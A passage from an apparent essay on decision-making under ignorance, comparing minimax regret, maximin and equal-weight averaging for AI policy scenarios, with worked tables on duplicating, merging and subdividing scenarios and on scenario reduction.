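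Maskin proposes a related condition: adding a scenario in which all the options score the same shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose the analyst adds a catastrophe that no policy can prevent, with a payoff of 0 for every strategy. Maximin then ranks all three strategies equally, since each has a worst payoff of 0, and Hurwicz's rule with α at 0.4 switches from Hedge to a tie between Accelerate and Prepare. Minimax regret and the equal-weight average still pick Hedge. This seems a serious weakness for AI planning in the rules that use only the best and worst payoffs, because lists of AI futures often include one in which everything goes wrong.

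Whether menu dependence is a less serious fault than sensitivity to duplicates depends on the planner. In AI policy, menu dependence may be easier to control. A government can remove Halt from the menu if it would never adopt it, but it would find it harder to rule out a second kind of rapid progress. Still, it is hard to explain to a minister why a strategy that was never going to be chosen can affect which of the others is.

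### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Gustafsson uses a similar conflict to defend equal weights. His theorem concerns five conditions: menu independence, duplication invariance, symmetry, transitivity and strong dominance. His version of symmetry means that two options tie if they are the only ones available, one has the other's payoffs with two scenarios swapped, and neither scenario is more probable than the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Strong dominance means that an option ranks above another if it is never worse and is better in at least one scenario.

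He starts with two options and two scenarios:

| Payoff | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

He then splits scenario B into B1 and B2 and adds an option, which gives what he calls Situation Five:

| Payoff | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The proof moves between these tables:

1. In the small table, swapping A and B turns X into Y, so X and Y tie by symmetry.
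2. Splitting B into B1 and B2, before Z is on the menu, only duplicates a scenario. X and Y still tie.
3. Adding Z doesn't affect how X and Y compare, by menu independence. They tie in Situation Five.
4. Take X off the menu. Swapping A and B2 turns Y into Z, so Y and Z tie by symmetry.
5. Put X back. By menu independence, Y and Z still tie.
6. By transitivity, X and Z tie in Situation Five.

But Z does as well as X in A and B2 and better in B1, so strong dominance requires that Z rank above X. The five conditions therefore contradict one another.

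The equal-weight average avoids the contradiction at step 2, where Y's mean rises to 5/3 and X's falls to 4/3. Minimax regret is consistent with every step. In Situation Five the best payoff in each column is 2, so each of the three options has a maximum regret of 1, and the rule ties X with an option that dominates it. Minimax regret also violates menu independence, though no step of the proof shows this. If Y is removed from the menu, the best payoff in B2 falls to 1 and Z's maximum regret falls to 0, while X's stays at 1, so the rule ranks Z first.

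This failure is easy to repair in practice. An option that dominates another has regrets at least as small in every scenario, so a dominated option can tie for the lowest maximum regret but can't have it alone. An analyst who finds a tie can strike out any dominated option before choosing. In Situation Five that removes X and leaves Y and Z. (Comparing worst payoffs wouldn't break this tie, since every option's worst payoff is 1.) The choice still ignores duplicates, because copying a column can't create or remove dominance. A planner who only needs to choose one option can therefore avoid choosing a dominated one. The repair doesn't refute Gustafsson, because the repaired ranking isn't transitive, since X ties with Y and Y with Z, but Z beats X. On the AI table Hedge wins by 3 points, so there is no tie to break.

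Gustafsson argues that if sensitivity to duplicates disqualifies the equal-weight average, it disqualifies every plausible rule, because a rule that ignores duplicates has to break one of the other four conditions. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't determine which condition to drop. Binmore would keep duplication invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, points out that other theorists have contested strong dominance for risk-averse people and menu independence for polite ones (who might decline the last slice of cake but take one of two). He adds that these objections don't apply to someone who cares only about, say, immediate pleasure, and that such a person still can't satisfy all five conditions.

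There is also some room to resist step 3. B1 and B2 are duplicates when only X and Y are available, but not once Z is added, because Z yields 2 in one and 1 in the other. A planner who defines duplicates by the options under comparison can say that adding Z makes a previously irrelevant distinction relevant, so X and Y need not be ranked as they were before. This rejects menu independence, but for a reason that applies to this case.

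### Sinn's argument for equal weights

Gustafsson defends equal weights by arguing against the standard they fail to meet. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, tries to derive equal weights directly. He builds on a trick from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and a player wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of the ball drawn. People usually pay less to play than they would if they knew the balls were half black and half white. But a player who tosses a coin to pick a colour wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains.

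Sinn extends this to any number of scenarios. Accelerate is like a ticket that pays 10, 8 and 0 in the three scenarios. Rotating the payoffs gives two more tickets, one paying 0, 10 and 8 and one paying 8, 0 and 10. A planner with no idea which scenario is more plausible should be indifferent among the three tickets, and so between holding Accelerate and rolling a fair die to pick a ticket. Whichever scenario occurs, a ticket picked this way has a one-third chance each of paying 10, 8 and 0. Accelerate must then be worth as much as a lottery with those known odds, so each scenario gets a weight of one third.

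The step with the die uses the independence axiom: replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good. Minimax regret violates this axiom if the planner judges the die by its average payoff in each scenario. Each ticket has a maximum regret of 10, but the die has an average payoff of 6 in every scenario, so its maximum regret is only 4. The obvious objection to preferring the die is that once it has landed, the planner holds one of the same three tickets and again faces a maximum regret of 10. Reasonable people differ on this, but their dispute is about how to treat risk, not how to list scenarios.

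Sinn's other premise, that the three tickets tie, matters more for duplicates. He argues that a planner who preferred one ticket would reveal a belief that some scenario is more plausible. This is convincing for a fixed list, but a planner who is just as ignorant about a four-column list, with Rapid progress entered twice, should by the same reasoning weight those four columns equally. Accelerate then has an even chance of yielding 0. Sinn's argument therefore supports equal weights on any given list but doesn't determine which list to use.

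He solves part of this problem by drawing the possibilities as a tree and dividing the weight equally at each fork. If the first fork is between Plateau, Steady and Rapid progress, and Rapid progress then splits in two, each kind of rapid progress gets a sixth, so their total is still a third. This works well as long as people agree on the tree. The French mathematician d'Alembert used an unusual one to work out how likely heads is to come up at least once in two throws of a coin. He thought the second throw unnecessary after a head, so he counted three cases (heads, tails then heads, tails twice) and answered two thirds. The right answer is three quarters. Sinn accepts that d'Alembert should have used thirds if he really saw no difference in plausibility between the cases, but a proper tree would have given them weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter.

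Savage posed a harder problem, in which someone draws two balls from an urn that contains two white, two black or one of each. If these three cases get equal weight, the mixed pair has probability 1/3. If the order of drawing counts, there are four equally weighted cases, and the mixed pair has probability 1/2. Sinn advises someone who can't decide between these divisions to give each half the weight, which makes the probability 5/12.

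An analyst who applies the same method to the AI table, and can't decide whether Rapid progress is one scenario or two, would give it a weight of 5/12, about 42 percent, and split the rest between Plateau and Steady. Prepare then wins with a mean of 6.21 against Hedge's 6.17. If a colleague proposes a third division, with Rapid progress listed three times, its weight rises to about 48 percent, so people can pad the list of divisions as easily as the list of scenarios.

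### Ignorance without probabilities

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) keeps the principle that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should believe each equally. He thinks the contradictions it produces come from assuming that ignorance has to take the form of probabilities. He repeats an example from Keynes about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Equal belief gives France a probability of 1/3, but this rises to 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are combined as "the British Isles".

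Norton finds it far-fetched that one of those lists is the right one, and adds that even if one were, the paradox would return for anyone too ignorant to know which. He also gives an example in which neither description could have a better claim. A glass contains wine and water, with no more than twice as much of either as of the other. Spreading belief evenly over the ratio of water to wine, from 1/2 to 2, gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water. Spreading it evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives 1/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so any argument for one applies equally to the other.

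Norton proposes giving the same degree of belief to every claim that might be true or false, including claims that contain others. Complete ignorance about the AI scenarios would then mean believing "rapid progress" as much as "no rapid progress", and likewise for Plateau and Steady. Probabilities can't represent this, because each of the three scenarios would need a probability of one half, and they would add up to one and a half instead of one. Norton therefore holds that equal probabilities describe someone who is only partly ignorant and knows enough to identify the right list.

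This is a strong objection to calling equal weights neutral. It gives less support to minimax regret, since maximin needs no probabilities either. It also poses a problem for planners, because a government that began in complete ignorance about AI would want to learn from the next year of results. Norton acknowledges that the state of ignorance he describes resists ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

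### A privileged list and a thousand black ravens

If equal weights require the right list of states, we need a way to identify that list, and Gustafsson suggests a principle. Two states count as distinct if some possible option has different outcomes in them, and two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. He writes "possible" instead of "available" because otherwise adding an option could split a state in two, and the ranking of the old options would still depend on the menu.

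Applied to AI, the principle leaves far more scenarios than any workshop could list. Accelerate, Hedge and Prepare each have the same payoff whether rapid progress comes from larger training runs or better algorithms. But a cap on the size of data centres is also a possible option, and it would presumably slow progress from larger training runs more. The two scenarios therefore count as separate states, even if no government is considering a cap. Gustafsson concedes that his proposal would probably increase the number of states enormously, but says he aimed to show that every plausible rule faces the problem, not to solve it.

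Schwarz doubts that the principle gives good advice even where someone can apply it. Imagine that you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black. Deal A pays £1 if the next raven is black and deal B pays £1 if it isn't. There are many ways for a raven not to be black, and since some possible bet would distinguish each of them, each counts as a state. Equal weights then favour deal B, so after 1,000 black ravens you would bet against another. (Schwarz suspects that the number of states is in fact infinite, in which case he isn't sure the rule is coherent at all.)

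Gustafsson could answer that his rule covers only states for which the planner has no probabilities, and someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens does have them. I think that answer is correct, but it means his rule isn't much use to AI planners, because they also have evidence. Benchmarks, investment figures and past forecasts all bear on whether progress will be rapid.

Schwarz goes further. He thinks people facing a decision can always assign at least vague probabilities, and that the rules for deciding without them are all terrible. In his example, you are offered a deal on a discarded plastic bag. You pay a penny if it contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin, you reject the deal. Under minimax regret, you accept it, since refusing risks a regret of a million pounds and accepting risks a regret of a penny. But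 if the penalty were a little over a million pounds, you would refuse under minimax regret too, even though nobody seriously expects the bag to contain such an object.

He prefers a version of equal weighting that draws on the philosopher Roger White, who gives two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. As Schwarz says, this is no longer really a rule for deciding in ignorance. It tells people to form degrees of belief first and then act on them.

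### When copies carry evidence

The best case against duplication invariance is one in which the repeated columns carry information about probability. Suppose someone bets on the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. "Heads then tails" and "tails then heads" have the same payoffs for every such bet, so they are duplicates. An analyst who deletes one of them and weights the remaining three columns equally gives the mixed result a probability of 1/3, whereas equal weights on all four columns give the correct probability of 1/2.

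Something similar can happen with AI scenarios. Suppose three groups each conclude that progress will be rapid, one from benchmark trends, one from a survey of experts and one from a model of research productivity. Each group adds an identical column. The agreement of three independent methods is evidence, and deleting two of the columns as redundant seems to discard that evidence.

The number of columns is a poor measure of that evidence, however. Suppose each scenario starts with a probability of one third, and each group was 1.3 times as likely to reach its conclusion if rapid progress is coming as if it isn't. If the groups worked independently, the odds on rapid progress rise from 0.5 to about 1.1, a probability of 52 percent. If all three relied on the same published forecast, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 39 percent. An equal-weight average over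 the five columns gives rapid progress 60 percent in both cases, which makes Prepare the best choice both times, whereas Hedge would be better at 39 percent.

This kind of evidence therefore belongs in explicit weights, where a critic can ask how independent the groups were and whether 1.3 is a fair figure. Duplicates then don't affect the result, because an analyst who combines identical columns adds their weights. In the coin example, each mixed sequence has a weight of a quarter, so the combined column has a weight of a half. The requirement to ignore duplicates is then reasonable for a rule that uses only a table of payoffs, because the table doesn't show whether a second identical column represents independent work or was just typed in twice. The analyst can often tell, and should record who proposed each scenario and why before deleting any copies.

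## Merging and subdividing scenarios that differ

Analysts usually split a scenario because they think the versions would turn out differently, and this kind of split can change the minimax-regret choice.

Suppose the analyst replaces Rapid progress with two variants. In the dangerous variant, AI systems that nobody can reliably control do serious damage, so safeguards matter even more than in the original table. In the benign variant, the systems are easy to control.

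| | Payoff, dangerous | Payoff, benign | Mean payoff | Regret, dangerous | Regret, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −10 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Hedge | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Prepare | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Each strategy's mean payoff across the Rapid variants matches its payoff in the original Rapid column. But the maximum regrets are now 22 for Accelerate, 9 for Hedge and 8 for Prepare, so minimax regret now selects Prepare instead of Hedge. Prepare's maximum regret still comes from Plateau. Hedge's comes from the dangerous variant, where its payoff is 9 points below Prepare's. The single Rapid column showed only part of that shortfall.

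A different analyst might subdivide Plateau instead of Rapid progress. In a boom, firms find many profitable uses for existing AI, and the payoffs are 20 for Accelerate, 9 for Hedge and 2 for Prepare. In a slump, investors give up on AI, and the payoffs are 0, 5 and 2. The boom and slump payoffs also average to the original column, but in the boom Hedge's regret is 11 and Prepare's is 18.

| Maximum regret | Accelerate | Hedge | Prepare | Choice |
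|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 5 | 8 | Hedge |
| Rapid subdivided | 22 | 9 | 8 | Prepare |
| Plateau subdivided | 10 | 11 | 18 | Accelerate |
| Both subdivided | 22 | 11 | 18 | Hedge |

Each strategy wins on at least one of these lists. A workshop that subdivides only the future its members know best can therefore unintentionally bias the recommendation. In this example, subdividing both scenarios makes Hedge win again, so an analyst who subdivides one scenario should at least try to subdivide the others.

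### Dividing the weight as well

A probability-weighted average can stay the same under these subdivisions. Suppose each original scenario has a probability of one third, and the analyst divides Rapid's third into two sixths. Hedge's mean is (7 + 7)/3 + (3 + 7)/6 = 6.33, as before, and the means for Accelerate and Prepare stay at 6 and 5.67.

This works only if the analyst divides the weight. An equal-weight average over the four columns gives the same means as listing Rapid progress twice, so Prepare ranks first.

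Duplicating a scenario doesn't affect minimax regret, which requires no probabilities. A weighted average stays the same when a scenario is split into variants that average to the original column, but someone has to say how likely each variant is.

That judgement can decide the result. Let q be the dangerous variant's share of Rapid's probability. The original column is correct only if q is 50 percent. If q is 25 percent, Rapid's average payoffs are 5, 6 and 9, and Accelerate has the highest mean over the whole list. Hedge has the highest mean only when q is between about 44 and 75 percent, and Prepare has the highest mean above that range. Prepare is the minimax regret choice whether q is 90 percent or 1 percent.

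### Letting one scenario stand for two

Merging scenarios raises the same problem as splitting them. For the minister who only wants to know whether AGI is coming soon, the analyst could use either Steady or Plateau to represent both. If the analyst keeps Steady, the maximum regrets are 10 for Accelerate, 5 for Hedge and 3 for Prepare, so Prepare wins. If the analyst keeps Plateau, they are 10, 5 and 8, so Hedge wins.

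This kind of merging can also change which option has the highest weighted average. If Steady gets Plateau's third of the weight as well as its own, Prepare has the highest mean, at 6.67. If Plateau gets Steady's third instead, Accelerate has the highest mean, also at 6.67.

Averaging the two columns looks fairer, but the analyst has to choose the shares. Let w be Plateau's share of the merged scenario. The merged payoffs are 8 + 2w for Accelerate, 7 for Hedge and 5 − 3w for Prepare. Accelerate is always the best of these, so Prepare's regret is

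(8 + 2w) − (5 − 3w) = 3 + 5w.

Hedge's maximum regret is still 5, under Rapid progress, so Prepare wins when w is below 0.4 and Hedge wins when w is above it. With equal shares, Hedge wins by only half a point. The analyst has to estimate how likely a plateau is compared with steady progress, though minimax regret was meant to make such estimates unnecessary. Keeping one scenario as representative doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to setting w to 0 or 1.

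The analyst also cannot merge two futures by imagining one halfway between them. Steady progress is roughly halfway between a plateau and rapid progress, but its payoffs are 8, 7 and 5, while the averages of the Plateau and Rapid payoffs are 5, 6 and 6. Accelerate does well at a moderate pace and very badly at a fast one, so scoring only the middle future leaves out Accelerate's worst result.

### Why averaging never raises maximum regret

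The changes in these examples follow a general rule. Suppose the analyst merges several variants of a scenario into one scenario m by averaging their payoffs with weights that sum to one.

1. In each variant, no option pays more than the best payoff there. No option's average payoff can therefore exceed the average of the best payoffs, and b(m), the best payoff in the merged scenario, can't exceed it either.
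2. An option's regret in m is b(m) minus its average payoff. By step 1, this is at most the average of its regrets in the variants.
3. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the option's regret in m is at most its largest regret among the variants.
4. The other columns are unchanged, so the option's maximum regret can't rise.

The proof also shows that subdividing a scenario never lowers any option's maximum regret, provided that the variants average to the original column. Merging scenarios by averaging can therefore understate maximum regret but never overstate it.

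The gap in step 2 has a useful meaning. It equals

(average of the best payoffs in the variants) − b(m),

and is the same for every option. For the two kinds of rapid progress, the best payoffs are 12 and 10, with an average of 11, while b(m) is 10. The gap is 1. Across the two variants, the average regrets are 11, 6 and 1, and in the merged column they are 10, 5 and 0.

A government that knew rapid progress was coming, and thought the variants equally likely, could expect a payoff of 11 if it learned which variant was true before choosing. Without that information, it could expect at most 10, by choosing Prepare, so the information is worth one point. This is the *expected value of perfect information*, which *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) defines as the mean of the best payoffs minus the best mean payoff.

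*Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this quantity as the expected loss from acting on the average case. It is never negative, and is zero if one option is best in every variant.

We can also calculate how much of this value a coarse list captures. *Towards the full information chain theory* (Perevalov and Grace, 2013) divides the value of perfect information into the value of learning which group of scenarios is true and the value that remains inside the groups. With weights of a third each on Plateau and Steady and a sixth on each of the two Rapid scenarios, learning everything is worth 3.33 points. Learning only whether the future is Plateau, Steady or Rapid is worth 3. The remaining 0.33 is the one-point gap inside Rapid multiplied by Rapid's probability of one third.

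Merging two scenarios isn't necessarily safe when the gap is small, because the merge can still lower an option's maximum regret. Accelerate is best in both Plateau and Steady, so learning which of them is true has no value. Yet merging them in equal shares lowers Prepare's maximum regret from 8 to 5.5, because it averages regrets of 8 and 3. Merging the two kinds of rapid progress lowers Hedge's regret from 9 to 5. Averaging 9 with 3 accounts for three points of that drop, and the value of information accounts for only one.

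### What a coarse list hides

In a regret table, every scenario has at least one option with zero regret. When an analyst merges very different futures into one scenario, some option will therefore seem to need no hedge, even if it would be disastrous in one of those futures.

Suppose the analyst organises the list around the current trend. Steady becomes "the trend holds", while Plateau and Rapid progress merge into "the trend breaks", with Plateau given 60 percent of the weight. The merged payoffs are 6 for Accelerate, 6.2 for Hedge and 5.2 for Prepare. Their maximum regrets across the two scenarios are 0.2, 1 and 3. Accelerate is now the minimax-regret choice, although it still scores 0 if progress is rapid.

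Hedge is useful because nobody knows which way the trend will break. It scores 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so averaging hardly affects it. Accelerate scores 10 and 0, and in the average the good result makes up for the bad one. Learning which way the trend breaks would be worth 3.8 points here, which suggests that the merged scenario hides an important choice.

Some hedges depend on learning before committing. For example, a testing programme might show which kind of rapid progress is under way in time for the government to choose between Prepare and Accelerate. If running the programme lowers the score by c points, this option scores 12 − c in the dangerous variant and 10 − c in the benign one. Its average of 11 − c is higher than Prepare's 10 whenever c is below 1. An analyst who has only one Rapid column to score has no reason to think of this option, because that column doesn't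 separate the two variants.

If the analyst merges the entire list into one column, the option with the highest weighted average payoff has zero regret, so minimax regret picks the same option as a weighted average. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems*, discuss this as the midpoint method, a standard shortcut in problems with too many options to compare one by one. With K equally weighted scenarios, the option it picks has a maximum regret at most K times the lowest possible. This is a weak guarantee for an analyst with three columns, because it allows up to three times that minimum.

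Merging only some of the scenarios can also lead to a much worse choice. Chassein and Goerigk give a route-finding example with four scenarios, in which the best path has a maximum regret of 1. After they average the scenarios in pairs, a different path appears to have a maximum regret of 1, but its maximum regret across the original four scenarios is 4.

When two scenarios are merged, averaging their regrets instead of recalculating regret from the averaged payoffs keeps the value of information in the merged column. If the two scenarios have equal shares, the resulting choice has a maximum regret at most twice the lowest possible, because regrets can't be negative and so the larger of two regrets is at most twice their average.

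In the "trend breaks" example, the averaged regrets are 4, 3.8 and 4.8, and Hedge narrowly becomes the choice again. But the repair doesn't always recover the original choice. For the two kinds of rapid progress, it gives averaged regrets of 11, 6 and 1. Hedge then has a lower maximum regret than Prepare (6 against 8), whereas Prepare has the lower maximum on the full list (8 against 9).

### A test before merging

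Before merging two scenarios, an analyst can compare each option's regret in one with its regret in the other. If the largest difference is smaller than the margin, dropping either scenario can't change the minimax-regret choice.

To see why, suppose the analyst drops t and keeps s. Dropping t can't raise any option's maximum regret, and it can't lower it by more than d, because each option's regret in s is within d of its regret in t. So if every rival's maximum regret was more than d above the chosen option's, the chosen option still has the lowest maximum regret.

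The test also covers averaging the two scenarios, whatever their shares. Suppose option A has its larger regret in s, and option B does best in t. B has zero regret in t, so its regret in s is at most d. B therefore beats A in s by at least A's regret there minus d. In t, B beats A by A's full regret in t, which is also at least that much. B must then beat A by at least that much in any average of s and t, so averaging can't lower A's larger regret by more than d.

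Plateau and Steady fail the test. Prepare's regret is 8 in Plateau and 3 in Steady, so d is 5, which exceeds the margin of 3. The warning is correct, because keeping only Steady changes the choice to Prepare.

Even when the test fails, the option chosen from the shorter list has a maximum regret on the full list at most d above the lowest available. Here, Prepare's maximum regret is 8 and Hedge's is 5, so choosing Prepare adds 3 points out of a possible 5. Goerigk and Khosravi (2022), in *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization*, derive similar limits, expressed as ratios, for worst-case costs instead of regrets. In one example, they keep 3 of 20 scenarios and can guarantee a worst-case cost no more than 4.2 percent above the best achievable.

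The distance test can also be too strict. Keeping Plateau and dropping Steady is harmless, although d is the same whichever one is dropped. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization*, give conditions under which removing a scenario leaves every option's worst case unchanged. One is that some other scenario is at least as bad for every option. Applied to regrets, this condition lets the analyst drop Steady, because each option's regret there is no larger than in Plateau. The analyst can also drop the benign kind of rapid progress, whose regrets of 0, 3 and 2 are no larger than Plateau's, but has to keep the dangerous kind.

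Other measures of how close two scenarios are can leave out differences in regret. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (2024) adds up the losses from using each scenario's best decision in the other. *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026) groups scenarios by the same kind of distance, on the sensible ground that similar-looking scenarios may need different decisions. But Accelerate is best in both Plateau and Steady, so the distance between those two scenarios is zero. The measure depends only on the best option in each scenario, so it leaves out the 5-point difference in Prepare's regret.

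A merge that leaves an average unchanged can also be wrong for minimax regret. Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, compare scenarios by their effect on costs. They note that if one scenario's costs are the mean of two others', it can replace all three in an average, with triple weight and no error. Suppose the AI table includes the original Rapid column as well as the dangerous and benign variants. Keeping only the original, with triple weight, leaves every mean unchanged, but it changes the minimax regret choice from Prepare to Hedge because it removes the dangerous column.

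Merging variants by recording each option's largest regret among them always preserves maximum regret and needs no weights. For rapid progress, this gives 22, 9 and 2. The resulting column doesn't describe any single future, and the analyst has to score all the variants first, so the merge shortens the published table but doesn't save any work.

### When to stop subdividing

Subdivision has no natural stopping point. The analyst could divide dangerous rapid progress by cause, by country or by how quickly governments respond. As long as the variants average to the original column, each division leaves the maximum regrets the same or raises them. Gustafsson's principle for telling states apart doesn't set a practical limit, since he expects it to increase the number of states enormously.

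On the original list, Hedge's nearest rival has a maximum regret of 8. Subdivision of this kind can't lower a rival's maximum regret, so Hedge can lose its lead only if some variant leaves it at least 8 points short of the best option. The analyst can ask the workshop whether anyone can describe a credible future in which that happens. If nobody can, further subdivision may still be informative, but it won't change the choice.

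It is hard to decide which variants are "credible". Someone can nearly always invent one in which Hedge fails badly, and under minimax regret that variant has no effect until it is listed, after which it counts in full. Deciding whether to list it is a judgement about probability, even though nobody writes down a number.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise that makes some of this judgement explicit. The planner keeps a few core scenarios without probabilities, but sets limits on the probabilities of the variants within each one. For each option, the planner then finds the highest expected regret that those limits allow.

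Suppose the analyst assumes only that, if progress is rapid, the dangerous variant is no more likely than the benign one. Hedge's expected regret under rapid progress is then at most half of 9 plus half of 3, which is 6. Accelerate's is at most 11, and Prepare's is at most 2. Once Plateau and Steady are included, the maximum is 11 for Accelerate, 6 for Hedge and 8 for Prepare, so minimax regret selects Hedge. Prepare would do better only if the analyst allowed the dangerous variant a probability above five sixths under rapid progress.

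This seems to suit AI scenarios well, because people who can't agree on the probability of rapid progress may still agree that one version of it is less likely than another. Unlike ordinary minimax regret, it also prevents a very unlikely variant from determining the choice by itself. Setting the limit is still a matter of judgement, and a critic may reasonably ask for a different one.

In some planning problems, adding a scenario that lies between the existing extremes doesn't change the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary prove this for planners deciding how much capacity to build, when the scenarios differ only in average demand and costs depend on the gap between demand and capacity in a suitably regular way. AI scenarios usually differ in more than one respect. For example, progress can be equally fast in the dangerous and benign variants, so speed alone may not distinguish them.

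### When a new option separates two duplicates

An analyst may also have to revise a list of scenarios that seemed finished. For example, if the government starts to consider the cap on data centres, the two kinds of rapid progress are no longer duplicates, as they were for the original three strategies.

| Payoff | Plateau | Steady | Rapid, larger training runs | Rapid, better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
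| Accelerate | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap | 4 | 5 | 13 | 6 |

The maximum regrets are 13 for Accelerate, 8 for Hedge, 8 for Prepare and 6 for Cap, so Cap wins. If the analyst had already deleted one of the two rapid scenarios as redundant, the winner would depend on which one was left. Cap still wins if the training-run scenario remains, but if the algorithms scenario remains, the maximum regrets are 10, 5, 8 and 6, and Hedge wins. Before anyone proposed the cap, it made no difference which of the two the analyst deleted.

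Withdrawing the option doesn't necessarily make the scenarios identical again. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish between the options a person can still choose and the menu used to calculate regret, which may include lost opportunities. Suppose parliament rejects the cap. If the analyst still counts the cap, the best payoff in the training-run scenario remains 13, and Hedge and Prepare tie with a maximum regret of 8. If the analyst leaves it out, the two scenarios are duplicates again and Hedge wins with 5. The analyst should therefore state which options regret is measured against, and keep any deleted columns in case the menu changes.

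## Finding the scenarios that decide the result

Usually only a few scenarios on a list affect the minimax-regret choice. An analyst can find them with a leave-one-out test, which involves dropping each scenario in turn, recalculating each option's maximum regret over all the others, and checking whether the choice changes. For the AI table, the maximum regrets are as follows.

| Scenario dropped | Accelerate | Hedge | Prepare | Minimax-regret choice | Equal-weight choice |
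|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 8 | Hedge | Hedge |
| Plateau | 10 | 5 | 3 | Prepare | Prepare |
| Steady | 10 | 5 | 8 | Hedge | Hedge and Prepare tie |
| Rapid progress | 0 | 3 | 8 | Accelerate | Accelerate |

Dropping Steady changes nothing, because no option has its largest regret there. Dropping Plateau removes the regret of 8 that kept Prepare from being chosen, and dropping Rapid progress removes the only regret Accelerate has. Plateau and Rapid progress are *deciding scenarios*, meaning that removing or altering either one can change the choice.

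Steady could become a deciding scenario too, but only if its payoffs changed a lot. Hedge's payoff there could fall from 7 to 1 and Hedge would still win, with a maximum regret of 7. A smaller change in Plateau would alter the result. If Prepare's payoff there rose from 2 to 6, its maximum regret would fall to 4 and it would replace Hedge. An analyst with a limited budget for better estimates should therefore spend it on Plateau and Rapid progress.

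Dropping a scenario never raises an option's maximum regret, so a rival can catch up with a clear winner only if the dropped scenario was the only one where the rival had its largest regret. At most one scenario per rival can therefore fail this test. With three strategies, at most two scenarios can change the choice when removed, even if the list contains 500 AI futures.

The test can miss a deciding scenario that has a duplicate. If the analyst lists Plateau twice, dropping either copy leaves the other in place, and Hedge still wins. The test then appears to show that neither copy matters, although dropping both would switch the choice to Prepare. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so the analyst should group similar columns and drop each group as a whole.

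When there are more options, more scenarios can affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary give an example with five scenarios and three projects, X, Y and Z. A planner can accept or reject each project, so there are eight possible selections. With all five scenarios on the list, minimax regret rejects every project. Dropping any one scenario changes the choice, each time to a different selection: X and Y, all three, X and Z, Y alone, or Z alone. The original choice was only narrowly the best, with a maximum regret of 9 against 10 for the next-best selections.

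### Choosing a level instead of an option

A government often has to choose an amount, such as how much to spend on AI safeguards, rather than one of three packages. Zachary proves that if the choice is a point on a line and the cost curves are convex, two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret answer, however many are on the list. A cost curve is *convex* if it never bends downwards. Here, that means each extra pound of spending saves less than the one before, and eventually less than it costs.

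The proof looks at the costs around the best level.

1. Let x be the level that minimax regret picks, and take a scenario in which regret at x is as large as in any other. Suppose that spending a little less would reduce regret in this scenario.
2. Spending less can't reduce the overall maximum, because x is already the best level. So there must be a second scenario with equally large regret at x, in which spending less would not help.
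3. By convexity, regret in the first scenario rises at every level above x, and regret in the second rises at every level below x.
4. No other level therefore gives these two scenarios a smaller maximum regret. An analyst who had listed only these two would also have picked x.

If spending more would reduce regret in the first scenario, the same argument works in the other direction. The only remaining case is that x is the ideal level in every scenario, so there is no trade-off between them.

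The other scenarios don't affect the result as long as their regret at x stays no higher than in the deciding pair. Within that limit, the analyst can rewrite them, delete them or add more. But a scenario that becomes more extreme than one of the pair can replace it. Zachary concludes that planners need to take great care over the two extreme scenarios, including whether they belong on the list.

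Slightly more scenarios can matter if the planner chooses several amounts at once, but Anderson and Zachary show that at most n + 1 scenarios are needed to determine the answer for n amounts. A government that sets both a safeguards budget and a limit on training runs would need at most three. Their version of the theorem also has a weaker condition on costs. When the planner chooses only one amount, it is enough that regret falls until spending reaches some level and rises after that, with a single best level overall.

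Some AI policies probably fail even this weaker condition. Suppose a testing programme achieves nothing until it covers every major developer. As spending rises, total cost first goes up, then drops when coverage is complete, then goes up again. The two-scenario result doesn't apply to a curve like that, so the analyst has to go back to dropping scenarios one at a time.

### A spending model with three scenarios

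Zachary works through a common kind of problem, in which a planner spends money to reduce a risk. The cost of the risk falls exponentially as spending rises, and the spending itself adds a linear cost. In each scenario the total cost of spending x is

b e^(−λx) + cx,

where b sets how serious the risk is, λ sets how quickly spending reduces it, and c is the price of a unit of spending. The cheapest level is log(bλ/c)/λ, using natural logarithms.

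Suppose the ideal level of spending on AI safeguards is 1 under Plateau, 2 under Steady and 3 under Rapid progress. With λ and c both equal to 1, the cost in a scenario with ideal level a is e^(a − x) + x, and the regret is

e^(a − x) − (a − x) − 1.

Spending one unit too little gives a regret of 0.72, while spending one unit too much gives only 0.37.

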